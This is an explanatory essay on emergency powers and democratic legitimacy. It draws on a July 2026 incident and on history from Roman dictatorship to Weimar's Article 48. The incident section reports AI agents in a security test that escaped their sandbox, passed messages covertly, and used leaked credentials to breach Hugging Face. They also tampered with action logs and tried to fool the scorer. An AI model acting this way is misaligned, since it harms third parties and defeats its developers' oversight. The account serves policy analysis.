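# Emergency powers and democratic legitimacy in an acute AI crisis

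## What emergency powers are and what an acute AI crisis would be

An emergency power is a legal authority, available only in a declared or defined crisis, that lets a government act without some of the approvals, procedures or limits that ordinarily bind it. Most democracies have such powers in their constitutions or statutes, and governments have used them in wars, riots, epidemics and financial panics. Artificial intelligence (AI) became another possible occasion for them in July 2026, when two models that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's servers. Within days, members of Congress had a bill to let the government order such models shut down. Whether a sudden AI crisis would justify emergency powers is partly a question about AI, but mostly an old question about which ordinary constraints a democracy may set aside when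 it must act quickly.

Governments act fast every day without emergency powers. A health inspector can close a restaurant on the spot because a legislature specified in advance when inspectors may do so, and the owner can appeal. Officials can use an emergency power only once its trigger has occurred, meaning the required facts, finding or vote. They can then issue emergency orders, which are binding commands they had no authority to give the day before, such as a command to suspend an AI model. A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people it binds have reason to accept it, because their representatives authorised it and can reverse it, and because anyone it hurts can challenge it. Every emergency power removes some of those reasons, at least temporarily.

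### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had the first well-known form of emergency powers. Two consuls, elected each year, shared the executive, and each could block the other, so a disagreement could stall the response to an attack. In a grave crisis, the Senate called for a dictator, and one of the consuls named someone other than himself, as custom required. The dictator had no equal who could veto him, and he held command until the task was done, for at most six months. In Livy's account, Cincinnatus, the usual example, defeated the enemy and resigned on the sixteenth day.

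The design separated declaring an emergency from choosing who would wield the power, two decisions that are dangerous to combine. The man who wielded the power also had no say in whether there was an emergency and could not extend his own term. The nearest modern equivalent of the six-month limit is the sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Rome used the office on and off for about three centuries and then let it lapse. Sulla and later Caesar revived the title in the first century BC without the six-month limit, and Caesar eventually became dictator for life.

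### What a government can suspend

"Suspending democratic procedure" can mean several things that have little in common except the phrase. It helps to picture a ladder, with the mildest suspension at the bottom:

1. Notice and hearings. An agency gives its order first and listens to the company afterwards.
2. A legislative vote. The executive makes a rule, or spends money, that would normally need a statute.
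3. Court review before action. Officials seize or shut down something, and a judge looks at it later.
4. Individual rights, such as privacy, movement or assembly. Human rights treaties permit a formal and limited suspension of some rights in a public emergency, which lawyers call derogation.
5. Elections. The government postpones the vote that could remove it.

Nearly all the argument about AI so far concerns notice and hearings. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposed that Congress exempt the licensing of AI models from notice-and-comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes the public's objections before adopting it. The paper argued that AI capabilities move faster than rulemaking. But it also warned that courts might strike down a licensing scheme on due process grounds unless it specified when a company becomes entitled to a licence.

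A real case came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called for public criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. These modest requests all concern procedure at or near the bottom of the ladder.

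Justifying one emergency measure does not justify a more drastic one. Suppose officials can show that a hearing takes two weeks and that a runaway model can copy itself in an afternoon. That justifies acting before the hearing, but it gives no reason to keep a judge from examining the order the next morning, since a later review does not delay the response. It gives even less reason to ban a demonstration or postpone an election. Officials who want to suspend a procedure have to show that this particular procedure would have hindered the response.

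### Three kinds of acute AI crisis

An acute AI crisis is a sudden event in which an AI system, or someone using one, threatens mass harm within hours to weeks, sooner than ordinary lawmaking usually responds. The time limit excludes slower harms such as mass unemployment caused by AI, which might be terrible but would leave a parliament time to debate it. Three kinds of event fit this definition, and they put pressure on different parts of the ladder.

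Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend and resists or escapes correction. The government would want to order the frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), and perhaps the cloud companies whose computers it rents, to stop the model, cut its network connections, keep the logs and lock up the model weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill that followed the July incident would also let officials order a slowdown short of a full stop. All of this would have to happen within hours. But as long as every copy is in known data centres, one firm can do most of it, and the government would have to skip little more than notice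 and perhaps a judge's prior approval.

Stolen or misused models are harder to stop. If a criminal is using a model through the developer's own service, the developer can close the account in minutes. If someone has stolen the weights, the developer can help only while they are still being copied. Ted Lieu, the California congressman behind the shutdown bill, concedes that developers are similarly limited with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The bill as written would not cover them, according to a news story his office republished, because a company cannot fix a model once the public has it. Once stolen weights have been copied, the government would tell hosting firms to delete copies and cloud providers to say who is running what, and it would send police to search computers. If the thief meant to make a pathogen, the government would also give orders to laboratories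 and their suppliers. The search could last for weeks and would almost immediately raise privacy and property concerns.

In an AI-run attack on infrastructure, most of the orders would go to the victims. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists utilities, financial firms, hospitals and communications systems among those at risk, and cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. A government would want a power company to disconnect the affected systems, switch to manual operation and share its logs that same day. It might also want an AI company to give defenders fuller access to its models. When Hugging Face, the firm that OpenAI's models broke into, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender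 from an attacker. Its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Proposals for AI emergency powers tend to be about switching models off, but an order to give defenders access might be more useful in this kind of crisis.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The incident there was a loss of control for OpenAI and an AI-run attack for Hugging Face. It shows how fast such an event can move and how little of it outsiders could see. It was not an acute AI crisis in the full sense, since nobody was hurt and the damage stayed small.

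OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. They worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, each in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

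They could discuss them because of a gap in the sandbox. Agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. On May 12, in an earlier training run, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator rights on the server. On July 4 they overloaded it and it went down. OpenAI's staff took it offline, closed some of the holes and restarted the tests on July 7. A day later agents had a new message board, where they spelled out messages in folder names, and were back on the internet.

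On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On July 11 agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to release confidential files, and soon they were running their own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and took four private code repositories. Some agents showed hesitation in their reasoning logs. "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope," one wrote. When another held back from running unauthorised code, a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

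Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI let examine the logs, counted 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack. The groups also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, said the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had actually worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This would not have helped them, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to beat. An official writing an emergency order on July 21 would have had only OpenAI's first account.

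In addition to the Hugging Face breach, agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure by July 19 and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Knowledge of these events spread slowly. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates, and two 2026 Reuters reports, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* and *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, cover the government's side.

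| Date (2026) | Who knew | What they knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to ExploitGym agents moving through the network; advised that the test could go on |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that someone had taken over Artifactory; its leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board |
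| By July 16 | Hugging Face, then the public | Announced an attack by an autonomous AI system, model unknown, and reported it to law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security team | Received an alert about odd use of credentials and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Both companies | Compared stolen credentials and realised that they were investigating the same incident |
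| July 21 | The public | Learned from OpenAI that its models were responsible |
| By July 23 | The White House | Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing |

Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify any. OpenAI's own chronology, a month later, supports the main point that the company did not learn what its agents had done until a week afterward.

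### What any official could have done

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, which left the government to rely on what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls "ad hoc legal contortions" with powers meant for other things. The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) pointed out that no rule required companies to keep a means of shutting off their models. The closest thing to an emergency power was the export-control authority that Commerce had used on Anthropic in June. Lieu wrote of that episode that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The order governed who could have access to a model, and it is hard to see how a similar one would have stopped a company from testing its own model on its own machines.

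California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their actions. The deception requirement therefore now looks easier to meet than it did at the hearing, though it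 is still doubtful that the incident meets the catastrophic-risk requirement.

The powers that officials did use were all for investigating what had already happened. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 4 that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked for hearings and an investigation.

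A government kill switch would have gone unused between July 8 and July 13, because neither government officials nor OpenAI's leaders knew there was anything to switch off. The bipartisan bill to require kill switches might not cover a repeat anyway, since it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The better chances to intervene came on June 27 and July 5, when OpenAI's staff had evidence and decided that testing could continue. A duty to report at that stage would have led someone else to review the decision, and it would not have required suspending any procedures.

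The case for a power to command is stronger for the days after July 20. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test that day without an order. But it did not stop all training and use of the research model until July 25, and on July 29 its staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

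## The case for and against setting aside ordinary procedure

A government with the power to command OpenAI after July 20 could have stopped the research model sooner, but it would have skipped a hearing, a court or a vote. Lawyers and political theorists have argued for about a century over when skipping such procedures is justified. Most of them had civil war, economic collapse or terrorism in mind. Their arguments apply fairly well to AI because they mainly concern who judges the danger and what that person may do while everyone else waits.

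### Dictatorship in defence of a constitution

Much of the vocabulary for debating emergency powers comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator holds a delegated, time-limited power to break the law in order to save an existing constitution, as the Roman dictators did. A sovereign dictator abolishes the constitution and creates a new one in the name of the people. Schmitt's example was the revolutionary governments of France, which ruled by force on behalf of a people that had no procedure for authorising them.

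This lets us test any emergency regime by asking whether the old constitution can come back afterwards. But Schmitt undermined that test in *Political Theology* (1922), where he argued that laws presuppose normal conditions and that nobody can foresee what an extreme emergency will require. The law can therefore at most name the person who decides that an emergency exists, and cannot guide the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that the power to decide that an emergency exists is then also the power to decide what counts as one. A dictator with that power can also decide when the emergency ends, so only good intentions separate a commissarial dictator from a sovereign one. Schmitt advised Weimar's last governments and sided with the Nazis after 1933.

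Contrary to Schmitt, a legislature can set conditions for declaring an emergency, and limits on the response, without foreseeing the emergency. Even if it can't predict how a model will escape, it can specify who must confirm the escape, how long an emergency order lasts and which court can review the order.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter was as blunt as Schmitt about the need for emergency powers. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948; 2011 edition), he wrote that a government which "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake" will not last. But his eleven conditions for using such powers include a rule that the people who will wield them must not decide to start or end their use. The government must also provide at the outset for emergency rule to end, depart from regular procedure no more than the crisis requires, and make no emergency measure permanent.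 Officials remain responsible for everything they do, and the government should include everyone who wants to defend the existing order, which in practice means a coalition.

The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 does badly by these standards. Nobody outside the executive had to agree that there was a danger before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

### Trading liberty for security

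After the attacks of September 11, 2001, two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defended emergency power without the language of dictatorship. In *Online Symposium* (2007), they reduce their case to two claims. The first is that rights have never been absolute and governments trade them off against security every day. The second is that the executive is better placed than the other branches to respond to an emergency, so Congress and the courts ought to defer to it more than they normally would.

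The claim that security and liberty trade off is less controversial than it sounds. In *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) describes a frontier on which more of one means less of the other, while a government whose policy lies below it can change the policy and get more of both. Critics have objected that many policies are below the frontier, and Vermeule replies that this is consistent with the thesis. He is right, but the thesis is then no help in judging whether any particular measure does more good than harm.

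So the argument depends mostly on the deference claim. Opinio Juris' *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (2007) says this claim requires an executive that aims at the welfare of the whole country and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. Posner and Vermeule rely on elections, party competition and some public scrutiny to keep presidents honest. They also acknowledge that in the broad sense the emergency "never ends", because terrorists can now do more damage than before, and they predicted that later presidents would keep the new powers. They are then defending a permanently stronger executive rather than an emergency power.

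In their 2003 paper *Accommodating emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule call the rival position "strict enforcement". Its supporters would apply the same constitutional rules in emergencies as in normal times, but those rules already let a government do more when it has a more compelling reason. They worry that frightened officials make bad policy and that courts which relax the rules remove the main check on panic. Posner and Vermeule think this fear of panic is largely unfounded.

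AI weakens one argument for deferring to the executive, which is that it knows more than Congress or the courts. A president knows more than a judge about terrorists because the president runs the intelligence agencies. But in July 2026 the relevant facts were in OpenAI's logs, and even OpenAI got the motive wrong in its first statement. The executive would have been faster than Congress or a court, but it probably would not have known much more.

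### Rules for people under pressure

Stephen Holmes, another law professor, challenges the assumption that rules slow people down (*In Case of Emergency*, 2009). He describes two nurses who rushed into his unconscious daughter's hospital room to give her blood. One read the blood type off the bag and the other read it off her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They spent precious seconds on this because people under pressure make mistakes, and giving her the wrong type could have killed her.

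Holmes argues that people need drilled rules, such as "always wash your hands", when a danger is urgent and familiar. If the danger is new but will last for years, they have time for a procedure that improves the decision, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. In Holmes's view, defenders of presidential power treated terrorism, a threat that would last for decades, as an emergency that required an immediate response. Speed and secrecy may help a government carry out a policy, but they probably make it worse at choosing one.

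An acute AI crisis is a hard case for Holmes's argument because it could be both urgent and new. Nurses give transfusions constantly, but hardly anyone has practised recapturing an AI model. Holmes can partly answer this, because people react in the same ways even when the danger is new. They freeze, fixate on one threat and hate to admit error, and rules can guard against all of that. AI companies could have a rule as routine as hand-washing that if an agent reaches the internet without permission, staff cut the connection before they investigate. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in late May.

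Rules can also do harm. Holmes cites a five-step checklist that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. A research-protection office then banned the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent.

In a 2002 essay, Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, challenged what she calls "the argument from speed", the claim that modern threats leave no time for democratic decisions. On September 11, the passengers of United Flight 93 learned by phone about the World Trade Center, checked the news with several people, took a vote and rushed the hijackers, all in about 23 minutes. The military had roughly twice that long after American Flight 77 lost radio contact but failed to protect the Pentagon.

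One aeroplane is weak evidence. Kahn, in *Democracy Won't Help*, replied that nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax letters, and Knight objected that nobody knew whether the passengers had brought the plane down. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the hijackers crashed it because the passengers were about to overpower them, which supports Scarry against Knight but doesn't answer Kahn. Scarry's later book, *Thinking in an Emergency*, has a better argument. As she explained to David Johnson of Boston Review, citizens can deliberate beforehand and build the results into protocols. For example, a surgeon who has rehearsed nine of ten steps has some attention left for the one that must be improvised.

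In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, the political theorist Nomi Lazar objects to the idea, shared by Schmitt and many of his opponents, that an emergency is an exception to the rules. On that view, she argues, either the rules lapse and officials may do anything, or every departure from them is wrong and the state can't protect anyone. She thinks that ordinary values stay in force during an emergency and that urgency and scale only shift the balance between them, as happens in a smaller way whenever police arrest someone. Officials therefore answer to the same standards as always. In her view, badly designed emergency powers are more dangerous than well-designed ones, but having none at all is worst, because governments then improvise them. Commerce's use of export controls against Anthropic looks like an example of this improvisation.

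### The tests in human rights law

Human rights treaties are close to Lazar's position because they treat emergencies as governed by law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) allows derogation only in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses almost the same words, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes the power as temporary, limited and supervised. Criddle and Fox-Decent, in *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law*, divide the inquiry in two. A government must first show that the situation is dire enough to justify any derogation, and then that each measure is strictly necessary.

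The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), which are guidelines and not binding law, fill in the details:

- Necessity: the danger must be actual or imminent, and "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. If ordinary measures would do the job, the government has to use those.
- Proportionality: the severity, duration and geographic reach of each measure must match the threat.
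- Temporariness: the government must end the derogation as soon as it can, and the legislature must promptly and periodically review the need for it.
- Rights beyond suspension: no emergency permits torture, slavery, retroactive criminal punishment, or derogation from the right to life or from freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

The principles also rule out complete deference, because under them the government's own judgment of necessity is not conclusive. They require the procedure for declaring an emergency to exist beforehand, which Holmes and Scarry would approve of.

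The July incident would clearly not have met the threshold, since it didn't threaten anyone's life, let alone the life of the nation. But an order to suspend a model might not need a derogation, because the ICCPR protects people, not companies, and contains no general right to property. The ICCPR's tests would matter more if a government began searching homes for stolen model weights or banning public gatherings.

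### What waiting costs

The word "imminent" doesn't settle what to do about a small chance of a terrible loss. A simple calculation helps here. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *h* the chance each day that a real threat becomes irreversible, and *L* the loss if it does. After *T* days a real threat is still reversible with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The expected cost of waiting that long is therefore

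*p*(1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*)*L*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.05. A real threat then has a 14.3% chance of becoming irreversible within three days. Because the chance that the threat is real is one in ten, the expected loss from waiting three days is about 1.4% of *L*. If the wait is 30 days, a real threat has a 78.5% chance of becoming irreversible, and the expected loss rises to about 7.9% of *L*.

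Acting at once does harm too. If the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, the order does damage *M* for nothing. Any order also sets a precedent that makes the next one easier to issue on weaker evidence. Call that harm *K*. If the wait is long enough to expose a false alarm, acting at once is better only when the expected harm from waiting exceeds (1 − *p*)*M* + *K*.

Some invented figures show how this works. Let the loss be $100 billion, the damage from a mistaken order $2 billion and the cost of the precedent $1 billion. Acting at once then has an expected cost of $2.8 billion. The cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, depends on the speed of the threat:

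| Daily chance of becoming irreversible | Wait 1 day | Wait 3 days | Wait 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

The government can wait a month for a vote under the slow threat, but under the fast one even a day is too long, and it should act first and seek approval later. In the middle row, the government should wait if the legislature can vote in three days and act first if the legislature needs 30. The break-even point is a little over six days.

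The formula assumes that the order works, though an order to a developer does little once thieves have copied the weights. It holds *h* constant, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face did most of their damage in bursts. It ignores the option of a short order that lapses unless the legislature confirms it, which would limit the harm from a mistake. It weighs every right, including those that cannot be suspended under Article 4. Perhaps most importantly, the official asking for the power will often be the one who supplies *p* and *h*.

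### How fast legislatures can move

Six days is longer than Congress needed in its two best-known emergencies. Franklin Roosevelt took office on March 4, 1933, during a run on the banks. On March 6 he closed every bank in the country, relying on a 1917 wartime statute that arguably gave him no such power in peacetime. Congress met at noon on March 9 and passed the Emergency Banking Act in less time than its members had taken to get to Washington. The House passed it after about 40 minutes of debate, the Senate followed by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

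Congress acted even faster in 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor early in the afternoon of December 7, Washington time. Roosevelt spoke to Congress at 12:30 the next day, the Senate voted for war 82 to 0 and the House 388 to 1, and he signed the declaration shortly after four o'clock.

The claim that legislatures can't act in time is therefore false as a general rule. But both were easy cases. Everyone could see the closed banks and the sunken ships, Roosevelt's party controlled both chambers, and the executive had a text ready. Many House members voted on the banking bill without seeing a copy, and the bill approved in advance Roosevelt's future orders under the 1917 statute as well as those he had already given. This looks more like consent than scrutiny. Kahn thinks Congress can nearly always stop a president from using force but has no interest in doing so until the public turns against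 it. Even so, a hurried vote puts members on record, and they can repeal what they passed. Some action also came before the votes, since the banks were already shut and the gunners at Pearl Harbor had fired back.

The bank rescue of 2008 is probably a better guide to a disputed AI crisis. The Treasury sent Congress its proposal on September 20, the House voted it down on September 29, and a revised version became law on October 3. An AI company that contested the government's facts might well cause a similar delay. With the figures in the middle row, a 13-day wait would cost $4.9 billion, which is enough to justify acting first.

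### Whether elections have to wait

Postponing an election is much harder to justify, because elections are how voters remove a government that has misused its powers. The United States voted on schedule during its civil war. Lincoln expected to lose in 1864, and that August he had his cabinet sign a promise to cooperate with his successor without reading it. "We can not have free government without elections," he said after winning. No votes from the seceded states counted, but the election could still have removed him. In 1944 Roosevelt ran for a fourth term while millions of Americans were fighting abroad, and more than two million service members voted by absentee ballot.

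Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War. The parliament elected in November 1935 had a five-year limit, which it extended five times, by one year each time. An election would have been hard to hold because bombing and evacuation had scattered voters and left the electoral registers out of date. The postponement was about as safe as one can be, because the main parties governed together from May 1940, Parliament had to vote again every year, and the House of Lords could have blocked any extension. Voters removed Churchill from office when the election was held in July 1945.

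Article 4 of the ICCPR does not list the right to vote (Article 25) among the rights that states can never suspend, so postponing an election only has to pass the tests of necessity and proportionality. An acute AI crisis lasts hours to weeks, so it would rarely justify a long postponement. It might justify a short one if it struck on polling day or corrupted the voter rolls. New York called off its primary on the morning of September 11, 2001, and held it two weeks later.

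### Whether AI is already an emergency

Some writers think the emergency has already begun. In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* cited an estimate of a 5% chance that AI would exterminate humanity and argued that the president could reasonably declare a national emergency immediately. Under its proposal, the president would put government-paid, nonvoting directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, with the right to read every internal document about AI development. The order would expire after a year unless those directors identified security concerns that justified renewing it, subject to review by the defence secretary. This arrangement breaks Rossiter's rule that the people who hold emergency power should not decide when it ends.

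The main reply is that ordinary law should deal with lasting risks. Lazar points out that the longer a threat continues, the more opportunity a government has to pass well-considered legislation. A city on a fault line, for example, can use a building code to manage the ongoing risk and declare an emergency only when an earthquake happens. No part of the plan for government directors required immediate action, and Congress could have debated it in 2023 or at any time since.

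A supporter could answer with the cost-of-delay formula. If a 5% risk of extinction were spread evenly over 20 years, each month of delay would carry a risk of about 0.02%, or some 1.7 million expected deaths. A loss that large seems to justify almost any emergency measure, but only if the measure removes the risk. Directors who can read documents but not vote would remove very little of it in a month.

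The better argument for setting aside ordinary procedure is that Congress had its chance to legislate, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in July 2026. That is a serious complaint about Congress, but it doesn't create an emergency power. Failing to agree is a normal way for a legislature to decline to act, and a president who could treat that as an emergency could override Congress on almost anything.

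## Weimar's Article 48 and Germany's postwar emergency constitution

In July 1930 a German president treated a parliament's failure to agree as an emergency, although there had been no invasion or uprising. The Reichstag, the elected chamber, voted 256 to 193 against a bill to close the budget deficit, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted a modified version by decree. He relied on Article 48 of the constitution of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919 that Adolf Hitler ended in 1933. West Germany's 1968 emergency rules are largely an attempt to prevent a repeat of these events.

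### How Article 48 worked

Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* (1919) has the constitution in English. Article 48 had five short paragraphs:

1. If one of the Länder, the German states, failed in its duties under national law, the president could use the army to compel it.
2. If public safety was "seriously disturbed or threatened", the president could take the "necessary measures" to restore it, with the army if need be. He could temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.
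3. He had to tell the Reichstag immediately about every measure, and revoke any measure if the Reichstag demanded it.
4. A Land government could take similar measures on its own territory when delay was dangerous, and the president or the Reichstag could cancel them.
5. A statute would supply the details.

The president alone decided whether there was an emergency. Every decree needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, but this was a weak check because the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* explains that the drafters wanted a strong president as a counterweight to parliament, a sort of substitute emperor.

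The Reichstag never passed the statute. Hindenburg objected to a draft in 1926 because it would have narrowed his powers. Reichstagsprotokolle's *Ausnahmezustand*, an index to the chamber's debates, records that deputies adopted a resolution on the missing statute during the debate on the interior ministry's 1930 budget, but no law followed. So no law defined a serious disturbance, specified what a "measure" could be or set a maximum duration.

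Lawyers disagreed about what Article 48 allowed. In the 1920s, most held that the president could suspend only the seven listed rights and had to respect every other article of the constitution. In a 1924 lecture, Carl Schmitt argued that the list limited only which rights the president could suspend outright, and that "necessary measures" could encroach on other articles too. He accepted that the president could not abolish the constitution or the Reichstag, and that a measure could not be a statute because it dealt with a particular situation.

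That last limit did not survive the budget crisis. Archivportal-D lists, among the chancellery files, a July 1930 legal opinion by Schmitt on whether the president could issue financial decrees in place of statutes. Schmitt said the president could, partly because presidents had already been doing it for years. In 1931 he called the president the guardian of the constitution. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen replied that a president is a party to most constitutional conflicts and so can't judge them, and that a constitutional court should guard the constitution instead.

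### Dissolving the parliament that objected

The Reichstag used its power to revoke the budget decree on July 18, 1930, two days after it was issued. The vote was 236 to 221, according to *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology by Weimarer Republik e.V. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag at once, then reissued the decree with some changes.

Hindenburg could do this because Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though "only once upon the same ground". He could get around that limit by giving a different ground each time. The election had to take place within 60 days, and the new Reichstag then had up to 30 days to meet. So for up to three months, no Reichstag was sitting that could revoke emergency measures.

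The election also made the next revocation less likely. In September 1930 the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists won 77, which gave two parties hostile to the republic 184 of the 577 seats (schreibers.ch). When Hindenburg signed a new package of decrees on December 1, the Social Democrats, still the largest party, voted against repeal because it could have led to another dissolution (Weimarer Republik e.V.), and they now had more to fear from an election than from the decrees. The government had expected this. *Crisis in Germany* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1930), a New Zealand newspaper report from that week, said that Hindenburg and Brüning were relying on the parties' "fear of the Hitlerites".

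Franz von Papen, who became chancellor in June 1932, issued an order that September dissolving the Reichstag on the stated ground that it might demand the repeal of a decree. Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the chamber, ignored the order and held a vote, in which 512 of 560 deputies opposed the government. The vote had no legal effect, according to Weimarer Republik e.V., and the dissolution stood.

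### The number of decrees

Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until 1925, had also used Article 48 heavily, first against uprisings and then to manage the economy during the hyperinflation of 1923. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923. The Reichstag also temporarily gave its lawmaking power to the cabinet in six enabling acts. But it kept legislating throughout, and the decrees became rare once the currency was stable.

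From 1930 decrees replaced statutes. The usual count is:

| Year | Statutes passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

These figures understate the change, since one decree could cover what would otherwise take many statutes. The December 1930 package covered 26 laws and a three-year programme of economic reform, according to the Wanganui Chronicle. The drafters had meant Article 48 for the rarest cases, as German History in Documents and Images points out, but under Brüning it became the normal way to govern.

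### From the Prussian takeover to the Enabling Act

On July 20, 1932, Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, the Land where about three in five Germans lived. The Social Democrats led it as caretakers, having lost their majority in April. Papen blamed them for failing to control street violence, and pointed to a clash in Altona three days earlier that had left 18 people dead. But Hindenburg had signed the decree, still undated, before that clash. The decree cited paragraph 1, on a Land that fails in its duties, and paragraph 2, on public safety. Papen made himself commissioner for Prussia, and the army took over public order in Berlin.

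Prussia sued, and Schmitt helped argue Papen's side in court. In October the court declared the takeover partly legal, as Weimarer Republik e.V. records. The judges found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so paragraph 1 did not justify the takeover, but they accepted the commissioner as a measure to restore order under paragraph 2. The ousted ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the national chamber of the Länder. The commissioner kept control of the police, the largest force in the country, and when Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, he put Göring in charge of it.

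An arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building on the night of February 27. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under paragraph 2 of Article 48. It suspended all seven rights listed there until further notice and let the national cabinet take over the powers of any Land. Police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents and could hold them without bringing them before a judge. Morsey describes the decree as the real basic law of the Third Reich, because it created a permanent state of emergency. It was one of 20 decrees Hindenburg issued under Article 48 between January 30 and March 23.

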